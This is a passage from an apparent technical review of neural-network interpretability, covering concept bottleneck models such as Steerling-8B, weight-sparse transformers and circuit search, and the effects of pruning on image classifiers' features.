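Researchers can avoid most human labelling by using other models to propose concepts, label examples with them, or both. Label-free concept bottleneck models use CLIP to score images against written concepts. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, for text classification, Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 to infer the concepts and CB-LLM uses ChatGPT to generate them. The paper uses simple adjectives as concepts for recognising hate speech and replies to it, because language models can easily judge whether an adjective fits a text.

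Label-free models save labour, but they don't solve the problem of leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested one by shuffling the CLIP scores among the training images, which destroys the connection between each image and its concepts. It also replaced each image's concept scores with the average for its class. The paper concluded that the label-free model leaked strongly because its second stage predicted the class from small differences in the scores. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in similar tests.

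Saralajew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers deleted the part of the image that showed a concept, and label-free models' scores for that concept kept 87–90% of their value. Espinosa Zarlenga says label-free models also still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

### Language models trained on concepts

A list of concepts long enough for classifying birds is far too short for a model that writes text, so CB-LLM adds a second, unlabelled pathway. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), CB-LLM's training uses an adversarial objective to remove information about the named concepts from this pathway, and a further penalty to encourage the model to rely on those concepts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many such methods for language models depend on an explicit concept list or have a single concept stage near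 the output.

Guide Labs applied the approach on a much larger scale in Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built its concept list. A program extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. A trained automated annotator then labelled passages totalling over a trillion tokens. People could not label that much text by hand, but Steerling-8B also learns the annotator's mistakes.

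Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens. Between the main network and the output layer, a concept module breaks the activation vector h into a sum:

h = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The discovered concepts have no labels, and the residual is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so each token's score is also an exact sum of three contributions. For example, a score of 2.0 might be made up of 1.2 from named concepts, 0.5 from discovered ones and 0.3 from the residual. Changing a concept's strength changes its contribution by a known amount.

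This decomposition shows how an active concept affects the next token, but not how the layers before the module caused that concept to be active. Because the residual also contributes to predictions, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* overstates the case when it presents the module as forcing every prediction through concepts that people can interpret. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that on new text the concept module supplied over 84% of the contribution to each token. That figure includes discovered concepts, so the share from named concepts may be lower.

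Training with labelled concepts appears to reduce performance only modestly. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. In a more controlled comparison, they trained models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small loss in performance that stayed the same as computing power increased. Larger training runs also produced better results on the company's interpretability measures, including how accurately the model predicted concepts and how well its concept directions matched their labels.

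An outside test of the model's main practical promise was much less favourable. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Steerling-8B to identify medical emergencies in short case descriptions. It detected 47 of 132 emergencies written by a doctor. For each type of emergency, the researchers then changed the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between detected and missed cases.

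| Concepts set to zero | Missed emergencies corrected | Correct detections lost | Total detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
| Emergency-related | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 39 |
| Random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | 44 |

Setting the selected concepts to zero worked best of the five strengths tested, but it still did more harm than good and was statistically indistinguishable from changing random concepts. Other settings based on concept values from correctly detected cases performed about as badly. Although the concept module's arithmetic is exact, it did not give users reliable control over a decision expressed in many tokens.

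The test used statistically selected concepts, and a user who chose them by name might have done better. It relied on keyword matching to decide whether an answer counted as a detection, and random changes altered so many answers that the model's performance on this task was evidently already unstable. Basu and colleagues describe the concept list as medical, but Guide Labs built it from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, so it may lack the distinctions that the task required.

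## Training networks with sparse weights and other constraints

Instead of using a list of concepts, researchers can restrict the network, for example by limiting how many units can be active at once or how many connections each unit has.

### Early attempts

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

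Here x lists the inputs to all the units in the layer, and softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) give outputs of about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but inputs of (4, 4, 0, 0) give only about (2, 2, 0, 0). A feature spread over two units loses strength, so training favours giving it a single unit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) credits SoLU with raising the share of units that respond to one recognisable concept, without making the model's predictions worse. But *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) points out that weaker activations can hide polysemantic units without removing them.

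Adversarial training has a different purpose, which is to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples. It minimises the loss after the most harmful change δ to an image within a limit ε:

min over w of max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y)

where w stands for the weights, x for the image and y for the correct class. The network then can't rely on faint patterns that such a change would erase. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) combined this with a term that keeps the network's internal activations similar for the original and altered images. Units became more likely to respond to real objects and parts, while accuracy fell by 1–4%. In 2019, Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that visualisations of adversarially trained networks look recognisable even without a regulariser.

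In the 2023 forced-choice experiments, such training made visualisations more helpful but did not clearly help when the examples were photographs. It may therefore improve the visualisations more than it makes the units themselves easier to interpret.

### Limiting the number of features per class

Researchers can also restrict the connections between an image classifier's last features and its classes. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) builds on a classifier called QPM, in which each class typically uses at most five features. Training begins with an ordinary network and an added loss term that favours diverse features. An optimisation procedure then selects a small set of features and assigns them to classes, and further training adapts the features to these assignments. Because several classes share each feature, it should detect something they have in common.

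When a network has few features and many classes, a feature often doesn't match a single human concept. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, each feature is used for 100 classes on average, and people could not name a single concept equally important to all of them. When Norrenbrock and colleagues trained QPM on a mixture of 200 bird species and 196 types of car, the model used many of its features for both birds and cars.

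MonoQPM splits such features after training and leaves the network's weights unchanged. For images that activate a feature, it records how much of each earlier channel was active, compresses each record to one number and looks for separate clusters. Each cluster becomes a concept, which MonoQPM connects only to the classes whose images belong to it. In three convolutional architectures, the concepts separated birds from cars perfectly, without any information about which dataset each image came from. On ImageNet, MonoQPM found about five concepts per feature.

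Norrenbrock and colleagues judged the split mainly by its effect on predictions. A photograph of a gull that activates a gull-and-car feature also raises the scores of some cars. If a classifier has to list enough plausible classes to include the correct one 88% of the time, these false signals make the list longer. On ImageNet, splitting the features cut the list's average length to 66% of what it had been. On the measure most sensitive to false signals, an ordinary ResNet-50 still did much better than MonoQPM on ImageNet, but slightly worse on the smaller datasets of birds and cars. The improvement from splitting is good evidence that the network had combined several distinct things in one feature, but it doesn't show that people would recognise the separate parts.

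### Training with almost all weights at zero

QPM has few features, so each has to serve many classes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead gave a network many units with few connections each. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero.

In each training step, the optimiser updates all the weights as usual, and the program then sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Suppose a unit has the weights 0.91, −0.06, 0.38 and 0.07, and only two may remain. The second and fourth become zero. If the next update changes the four weights to 0.90, −0.02, 0.37 and 0.40, the first and fourth remain, and the second and third become zero. The network starts dense, and the number of weights allowed to remain falls gradually over the first half of training. Ordinary pruning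 usually starts from a network that has already learned to use all its weights.

In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also allowed only one activation in four to be nonzero at each point where they applied a limit. Some activation sparsity made circuits smaller for a given level of performance, but too much made them larger.

They then tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the correct continuation after a variable is ".add" if the variable was originally a set and "+=" if it was originally a piece of text.

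For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that still performs it. A circuit consists of nodes and the nonzero weights between them, called edges. A node can be an MLP unit, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream, which they call a residual channel. The search learns an on/off switch for every node and minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. Nodes that are off are held at their average activation. The target loss was 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

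Circuits in sparse networks had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in dense networks that performed equally well on ordinary Python code. Removing a circuit, but nothing else, severely damaged the network's performance on that circuit's task.

Part of the sixteenfold difference arises because the measure counts edges. Two groups of ten nodes can have 100 edges between them in a dense network, but only a few in a sparse one. In the pruned vision transformers described earlier, circuits had far fewer weights but slightly more activations. A later replication of the OpenAI experiment counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits on two of three tasks, so the result does not depend entirely on counting edges.

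### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In Python, text that begins with a single quotation mark must end with one, and the same holds for double marks. In the networks' vocabulary, an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form a single token. The circuit for closing the text with the right mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. The opening token writes its identity into the residual stream.
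2. Two units in the first MLP layer read it. One is positive for both types of quotation mark and so detects that there is one. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to decide what to copy.
4. The head copies the value to the last token, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative one a single mark.

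To illustrate the attention step, suppose the opening mark has an attention score of 5 and four other tokens each have a score of 0. The softmax gives the opening mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 4) ≈ 97% of the attention. If the opening mark's value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, and the other tokens' values are 0, the last token receives about +0.97 for a double mark and −0.97 for a single mark.

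Gao and colleagues simplified part of this description by treating the last token's query, which determines what that token attends to, as constant. They tested this on all kinds of code in the training data. Fixing the query raised the prediction error by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 nats for setting it to zero, so the simplification is good but not exact.

The circuit's two MLP units and two attention channels have 41 edges, including the 9 that the circuit uses. With so few edges, a researcher might be able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. However, only some of the nodes were monosemantic across all the training data. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, and each circuit took about a day of manual work.

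### A failure that the bracket circuit predicted

In another task, the network has to close a list with "]" or a nested list with "]]". The circuit detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A higher average indicates deeper nesting, and a second head favours "]]" when the average passes a threshold.

Such an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. In a text of eight tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.125 and two give 0.25, so a threshold of 0.2 would correctly separate flat lists from nested ones. In a text of 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, so the circuit would misclassify the nested list as flat.

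Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the complete network would make this mistake on long lists, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with "]]" by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These are strong tests because they derived the circuit from ordinary examples and used it to predict errors on unusual ones. Dense networks of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests they may use a similar method.

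The explanation is less complete than the one for quotation marks. The circuit's channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out attention channels and MLP units that have another 1,217 edges. They expect that the circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task.

### More units with the same number of weights

The main result about size depends on whether one counts all the weights or only the nonzero ones. Capability here means how well the network predicts Python code in general.

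| Change | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |

A matrix between two layers of 1,000 units has a million positions for weights. If 10,000 of the weights are nonzero, each receiving unit has ten connections on average. Doubling both layers while keeping 10,000 nonzero weights gives four million positions and an average of five connections per receiving unit. The larger network can do everything the smaller one can, since the additional units can be left unused. It also has more possible arrangements of connections, and its concepts can be divided among more units.

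The wide, very sparse network from the earlier comparison of four senses of size is the one that benefits. This fits the superposition account, in which features don't have to overlap as much when a network has more dimensions. Because this network is wide, the finding doesn't support the idea that networks with few units have clearer features.

Gao and colleagues got a different result about sparsity when they used a measure other than circuit size. They restricted each node in a circuit to two values, to see whether "on" and "off" were enough to describe it. At a fixed total size, networks with more nonzero weights were generally less affected by this restriction, although the results were noisy. Some features that people can understand need more than two values. One node in the bracket circuit has three, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

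### The cost of sparse training

Sparse networks of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as equally capable dense networks. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in these networks are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for dense multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues think these networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. Sparse training for interpretability is therefore not a practical way to compress a network, even though it leaves few nonzero weights.

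They also found it difficult to keep the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Llama 3.1 8B has hundreds of times as many. Circuits for more complex behaviour would be much larger, and people might need automated tools to understand them.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes either making sparse training more efficient or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense networks. Gao and colleagues first attempted extraction by training a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the type of quotation mark represented in the sparse network's activations and translated the change for the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to output the other type. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker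 effect.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a separate sparse network. They approximate each weight matrix W of a trained network by the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the language model GPT-2 Small and then adjusted the nonzero values. The result had a prediction error of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a network they had trained from scratch with about the same number of nonzero weights (26.8 million). The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training the sparse network, not counting the text originally used to train GPT-2. Yan and colleagues caution against assuming that every new unit is monosemantic.

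*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies a similar idea to attention, making its patterns sparse after training without increasing the model's prediction error.

### Circuits that the network may not use

A replication from early 2026 tested weight-sparse transformers on simple English stories. In two of the three tasks, both about choosing the right pronoun, sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense network at the same task loss. In the third, deciding whether a sentence should end with a question mark, only two of the sparse networks had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Many of the circuits looked interpretable.

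The researcher then gave the circuit search a nonsense task. The correct next word after a phrase such as "when Leo ran" was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No network trained on ordinary stories should have a mechanism for this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes. So a small, accurate circuit is not enough to show that the network normally performs the task that way.

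Some nodes also changed their role when the search turned off the rest of the network. One node was positive for male names in the complete network but negative for female names in the circuit. An attention head attended to the name in the complete network but equally to all tokens in the circuit. The circuit still worked because its remaining channels carried information only about names.

The circuits could also fail where the network succeeded. In one task, the network had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences in which the two had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The complete network was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. But when the researcher ran the search 100 times from different starting points, many of the circuits that met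 the target loss were almost always wrong on these sentences.

These results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. The search selects for small circuits with a low task loss, which it can find by turning off parts whose effects happen to cancel. The final normalisation step can also help by amplifying a weak signal once other signals are gone. When the researcher kept the amplification at its original level, the circuits became much larger.

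The replication also used a more permissive test than OpenAI's, setting inactive nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, but using them produced circuits of about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. One proposed remedy is to turn off random or deliberately difficult selections of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

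Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. The evidence for their quotation-mark and bracket circuits goes beyond a low loss. It includes manual checks of individual nodes and, for brackets, correct predictions of errors. The replication casts more doubt on the sixteenfold average than on these circuits, since the same kind of search produced all the circuits used to calculate that average.

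Yan and colleagues found a related problem in the sparse network they trained. On two of their four tasks, removing the circuit barely reduced performance or improved it. But only about 68% of the network's weights were zero, so it did not closely replicate OpenAI's sparsest networks.

### Describing individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied single weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one nonzero weight at a time and recorded where in a text the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

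To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and measured how much the prediction error rose. They then restored the weight only where the rule applies, and let r be the share of the damage that this repairs. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply repairs a share v. The score is

s = min(r, 1 − v)

The rule about "import" and "from" had r = 1 and v = 0, so it scored 1. A rule with r = 0.79 and v = 0.19 scores 0.79. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules such as "always".

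The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column gives results for the strictest test, which requires a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text. The two networks trained on simple stories come from the replication.

| Network | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
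| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two networks trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training data. Single weights usually have a smaller effect in the dense networks, which makes their scores noisier. This doesn't explain the whole gap, since sparse networks also did better among weights with effects of similar size. The choice of language model changed the results by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four networks.

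A unit's weights can show distinctions that its activation does not. One unit in OpenAI's network is active mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases.

At least 85% of the nonzero weights in the best network lacked a reliable rule. Some of these may have a clear role that the test misses, because most rules refer only to the current token or its neighbours, and a short Python function can't easily express a property such as "refers to a person". The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

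### Limiting activations exactly

Korznikov and colleagues restricted activations instead of weights. In each MLP layer of their Sparse Transformer, only the K most active units keep their values:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in and V_out are the layer's input and output weights, nearly all of which can be nonzero. Unlike SoLU, this rule keeps some activations and sets the others to exactly zero. The main network has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. It uses 8 of the 8,192 units in each MLP layer at a time.

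A language model described 100 randomly chosen units from their strongest activations, then used each description to decide which of 20 new passages activated the unit. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense network with the same prediction error and 66.7% for a dense network with the same number of units. Guessing would give 50%. Width alone therefore explains little of the improvement. The units included one for planning verbs, one for loud noises and one for the moral at the end of a story.

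Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 networks to measure the cost in performance, and summarised their prediction error as

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of MLP units divided by the width of the residual stream, which is 256. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many units to keep the same error. The main network needed eight times as many units as the dense network that it matched. As with sparse weights, clearer units came from a wider layer.

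The network can also be used to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because its output is known to be a sum of eight directions. An SAE given the correct dictionary size and number of active features found directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones averaged only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, averaged 0.709.

For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of 50 or fewer units kept at least 95% of the probability that the full network assigned to its prediction. The median size was 12 units. The search set all other units to zero, so the replication's warning about misleading circuits applies here too.

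### Putting an interpretability score into the loss

Sparsity encourages clear features indirectly. Researchers can instead add a measure of interpretability to the training loss, although the measures they have used often don't assess the features themselves. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes tree regularisation, which favours networks that a small decision tree can approximate. The size of the tree is not differentiable, so a second network learns to estimate the penalty. *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (2026) penalises a network when the relative importance of its inputs differs from what the user specified. Both methods make a network's overall behaviour easier to explain, but neither requires its internal features to be recognisable.

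*Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2022) penalises internal units whose activations change a lot when the input changes slightly. However, a stable unit can still respond to several unrelated things.

Class selectivity is closer to a score for recognisable units. If a unit's average activation is a for the class that activates it most and b for all other classes, its selectivity is

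(a − b)/(a + b)

A unit with average activations of 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for everything else has a selectivity score of 0.6. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) added this score to the loss of image classifiers. Rewarding selectivity increased it but reduced accuracy. Penalising it often did little harm, and one network became more accurate. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that a strong penalty did more harm when applied from the start of training than when introduced after five passes through the data.

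These experiments measured selectivity and accuracy but did not test whether people understood the units better. Selectivity does not always match how easily people can understand a unit. A fur detector is easy to recognise but has low selectivity because many kinds of animal activate it, and a unit that is highly selective for huskies may be responding to snow.

There is little direct evidence on whether training for an interpretability score makes features clearer to people. Related results suggest that a network could score well without its features becoming clearer. SoLU reduced activations but still allowed polysemantic units, and concept bottlenecks matched their labels while also passing on other information. Automatic scores for descriptions would be an obvious training target, but *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a feature can do well on them and still mix several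 concepts.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest training networks to increase the share of weights with a reliable rule. They measured only MLP weights, so this training might raise the share by moving hard-to-describe computation into the attention layers.

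## What compression does to the features of image networks

OpenAI's researchers made weights sparse to get readable circuits. Engineers compress networks for other reasons, so any effect on recognisable features is accidental. Researchers have looked for such effects in several image classifiers.

### Pruning ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau tested the three possibilities described earlier as hypotheses, using ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet. The hypotheses were that pruning leaves interpretability unchanged until accuracy suffers (A), improves interpretability (B) or reduces it (C). In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network from that point. Eight rounds leave 0.8⁸ = 16.8% of the weights, and ten leave 10.7%. The paper describes removing the weights "with the highest magnitudes", apparently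 a slip for the lowest.

They then ran Network Dissection on 2,048 units near the end of the network. The number of concept detectors, the number of different concepts and the accuracy all stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained, then began to decline. Three networks with different random starting weights showed the same pattern, which supports hypothesis A. In the abstract, Frankle and Bau put the turning point slightly later, when more than 90% of the weights are gone.

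Detectors for objects and scenes varied more from round to round than those for simpler concepts and were more likely to disappear under extreme pruning. Frankle and Bau suggest that losing these detectors may partly explain why accuracy falls.

Many individual units changed even though the totals stayed stable. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the original detectors were still detectors, and about 70% of those, or about 56% of the originals, still detected the same concept. Other units became detectors, which kept the total from falling much.

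Pruning may not be responsible for all of these changes. A small drop in IoU can put a unit below the cut-off, so that it no longer counts as a detector. Retraining can also reassign concepts to different units, and Frankle and Bau did not report how many detectors would change if they retrained the dense network from the same early point.

The experiment is a weak test of the superposition account, because it removed individual weights and left all 2,048 units in place. Frankle and Bau point out that deleting whole units might give a different result. Their retraining method also lets the network learn new features. The more common method, which keeps the trained weights and adjusts them briefly, might preserve more of the original features.

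### Deleting whole units

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, included the deletion of whole units. They pruned GoogLeNet in three ways, removing single weights, whole units, or all the weights through which a unit reads a particular input channel. Most of the networks then received 50 more passes through the training data. With 60% of the parameters removed by the third method, accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 72.1% for an unpruned network given the same extra training.

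Von Rad and Seuffert scored the networks with the Machine Interpretability Score, which measures whether the images that activate a unit look alike. The score's correlation with the share of weights removed was 0.092, so the amount of pruning accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the score. This also fits hypothesis A, but further results cast doubt on the score. Some networks that had not been retrained scored well even though they were right only about 0.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Von Rad and Seuffert explain that a network able to distinguish only colours would be nearly useless as a classifier, yet people could easily predict which images activate its units.

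The score was also low for the final layer, where each unit stands for a class and should be among the easiest to understand. In the three pruned networks checked, a final-layer unit's score was unrelated to how accurately the network recognised that unit's class.

An average score also doesn't show how many recognisable features survive when pruning deletes units. If a layer loses half of its units at random and the others don't change, half of the recognisable features are gone, but the average stays about the same. The averages were roughly 0.65 to 0.75, much lower than the 0.91 Zimmermann and colleagues had reported for GoogLeNet, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.

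### Which concepts predict the answer

A compressed network can keep its detectors but rely on different concepts. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) looked for this change in a ResNet trained on the CUB bird photographs and an Inception network trained on pictures of skin lesions. They pruned each network over 15 rounds, removing 10% of the remaining weights each time. After each round they built a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which computes concept scores from the network's activations and predicts the class from those scores with a linear formula. They treated the concepts with the largest weights in the formula as the most important.

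The paper lists the top three concepts for ten bird species at several stages of pruning, and these changed early. Of the 30 concepts listed for the unpruned network, 19 were still in the top three when 90% of the weights remained, 12 when 73% remained and 6 when 23% remained. For the house sparrow, the list changed from a grey breast, black upperparts and mainly brown colouring to a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. For malignant skin lesions, the list for the most heavily pruned model included a typical pigment network, which isn't a clinical sign of malignancy.

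Ghosh and Batmanghelich conclude that pruned networks stop emphasising the relevant concepts, and suggest that this is one reason they lose accuracy. But the network they studied was badly damaged rather than successfully compressed. With about 28% of the weights left, their bird classifier's accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48%, whereas Frankle and Bau's ResNet-50 had lost none at a similar stage.

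A top-three list is also an unstable measure. "Grey belly" and "grey underparts" describe nearly the same thing, so a small change in the activations can move weight from one to the other without changing what the network uses. Some of the unpruned network's concepts were doubtful too. Its list for the American crow, a black bird, included a grey crown and a grey forehead.

The concept model lost much less accuracy, falling from 75.7% to 66% at the same stage. By then it was more accurate than the network it was meant to explain. Ghosh and Batmanghelich trained a new concept model after each round, so its accuracy shows that the pruned network's activations still contained useful information about the birds, even though the network's own answers were often wrong.

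### Where the network looks

Other studies of pruning used attribution maps, usually made with Grad-CAM. This method takes the activation maps A₁, A₂, … of a late convolutional layer and calculates a weight α for each, which is the average effect of that map on the score for a class:

heat map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose two units have α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = −0.2. At a position where their activations are 4 and 5, the heat is 2 − 1 = 1. Where the activations are 0 and 5, the sum is −1 and the ReLU sets it to 0. The map shows where the evidence for the class lies, but not what the units detect there. Heat on a dog's head could come from a dog detector, a fur detector or a polysemantic unit.

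In *Less Is More* (2023), Merkle, Weber and colleagues asked people to judge such maps for a VGG-16 network that they had trained to recognise ten kinds of object and then pruned. They removed only weights in the convolutional layers, which hold about a tenth of the parameters in the standard VGG-16. In one experiment, they hid the 90% of each picture that mattered least according to Grad-CAM and asked online participants to name the object from the rest.

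| Convolutional weights remaining | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" or none of the listed classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.8% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.4% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| 1/4 | 82.1% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| 1/8 | 81.2% | 5.4% | 13.4% |
| 1/32 | 81.3% | 4.5% | 14.2% |

Merkle and colleagues call removing half the weights a "sweet spot" that improves both explanations and accuracy. But people gave only 14 more correct answers out of 2,500, which could easily be chance. The drop of about four points in their scores under heavier pruning is more convincing. The change also varied by class. From the unpruned network to the one with an eighth of its weights, people's accuracy fell from 88% to 76% for parachutes but rose from 90% to 97% for dogs.

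In another experiment, participants saw the heat maps of two networks side by side and rated which was more reasonable on a scale from −2 to 2. The average preference in every comparison was within 0.03 of zero. Participants barely agreed with one another (0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The network with an eighth of its weights did best in this experiment, although people had named the fewest objects from its maps in the other experiment.

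In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) used outlines of the objects in photographs instead of participants, and scored each heat map against the outlines in two ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total heat that falls inside the outline. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the hottest pixels that fall inside the outline, counting only as many pixels as the object contains. If a dog covers 1,000 pixels and 700 of the 1,000 hottest pixels are on the dog, the rank score is 0.7.

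Four networks trained on ImageNet were pruned in rounds and retrained after each round without resetting the weights. Accuracy and the map scores improved together at 15% sparsity in ResNet18 and at 25.8% in ResNet50. Swin, a vision transformer that processes images in local windows, improved only partly at 50%, where one of the scores got worse. The standard vision transformer ViT-B/32 showed no such improvement at any sparsity. Across all levels of pruning, map scores in the two ResNets held steady or rose as accuracy fell. In the transformers, several scores fell with accuracy, while others, such as those for ViT-B/32's attention maps, stayed fairly stable.

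These best points are weak evidence that mild pruning makes networks clearer. Cassano and colleagues compared many levels of sparsity using several kinds of map and two scores, so both scores would probably improve together at some points by chance. The best points also differ between networks. A map that stays on the object doesn't show that the network recognises the object well. In one example, as pruning progressed, ResNet50's answer for a tench changed from sturgeon, another fish, to chameleon and then Komodo dragon. The maps increasingly highlighted scales and the pattern of a net, which may look like reptile skin.

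The pruning studies can therefore reach different conclusions without contradicting one another. Suppose pruning leaves a network's bird detectors intact but makes its later layers rely more on branches and sky. The number of detectors and the similarity of each unit's images would stay the same, but the heat maps would shift towards the background. If two units exchanged roles, Frankle and Bau's consistency measure would fall, but the number of detectors and the heat maps might not change.

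### When pruning produces local features

In one case, pruning made a network's features noticeably more recognisable. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, used a fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives all 3,072 numbers that make up a small colour image. The network has no information about which pixels are neighbours, whereas engineers build local connections into convolutional networks.

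Pellegrini and Biroli repeatedly removed the smallest 30% of the remaining weights and retrained the rest from a point early in training. By the time they had removed 99% of the original weights, accuracy had risen from less than 9% to more than 12%. Both figures are low because the network was simple and had to sort tiny images into 1,000 classes, but guessing would give only 0.1%.

The surviving connections of a first-layer unit tended to come from pixels that were close together. At 99% sparsity, a unit had about 31 input connections on average, but some had many more. These highly connected units often read from a line or a patch of colour, and some had positive weights on one side of a line and negative weights on the other, which made them respond to edges. Removing the highly connected units reduced accuracy much faster than removing units with few connections.

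When Pellegrini and Biroli trained on smaller and smaller shares of the images, down to 2%, the benefit of pruning disappeared and the surviving connections looked random. They think that with few examples, random variation in the weights hides the useful pattern. *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) reports that they also compared repeated pruning with pruning in a single step, and argued that the repeated rounds were essential.

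This is evidence for hypothesis B in a network with unusually many unnecessary connections. The result probably doesn't carry over to ResNet-50, which has local connections from the start. Edges and colour patches are the simplest features that people can name, and Pellegrini and Biroli did not test whether pruning helps with more complex ones such as dogs or wheels.

### Distillation and the number of concept detectors

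A distilled network learns its features from scratch, so the choice of comparison matters even more. In *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared small networks trained on ImageNet to imitate a larger "teacher" network with small networks trained without a teacher. They counted concept detectors in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, averaging over three training runs.

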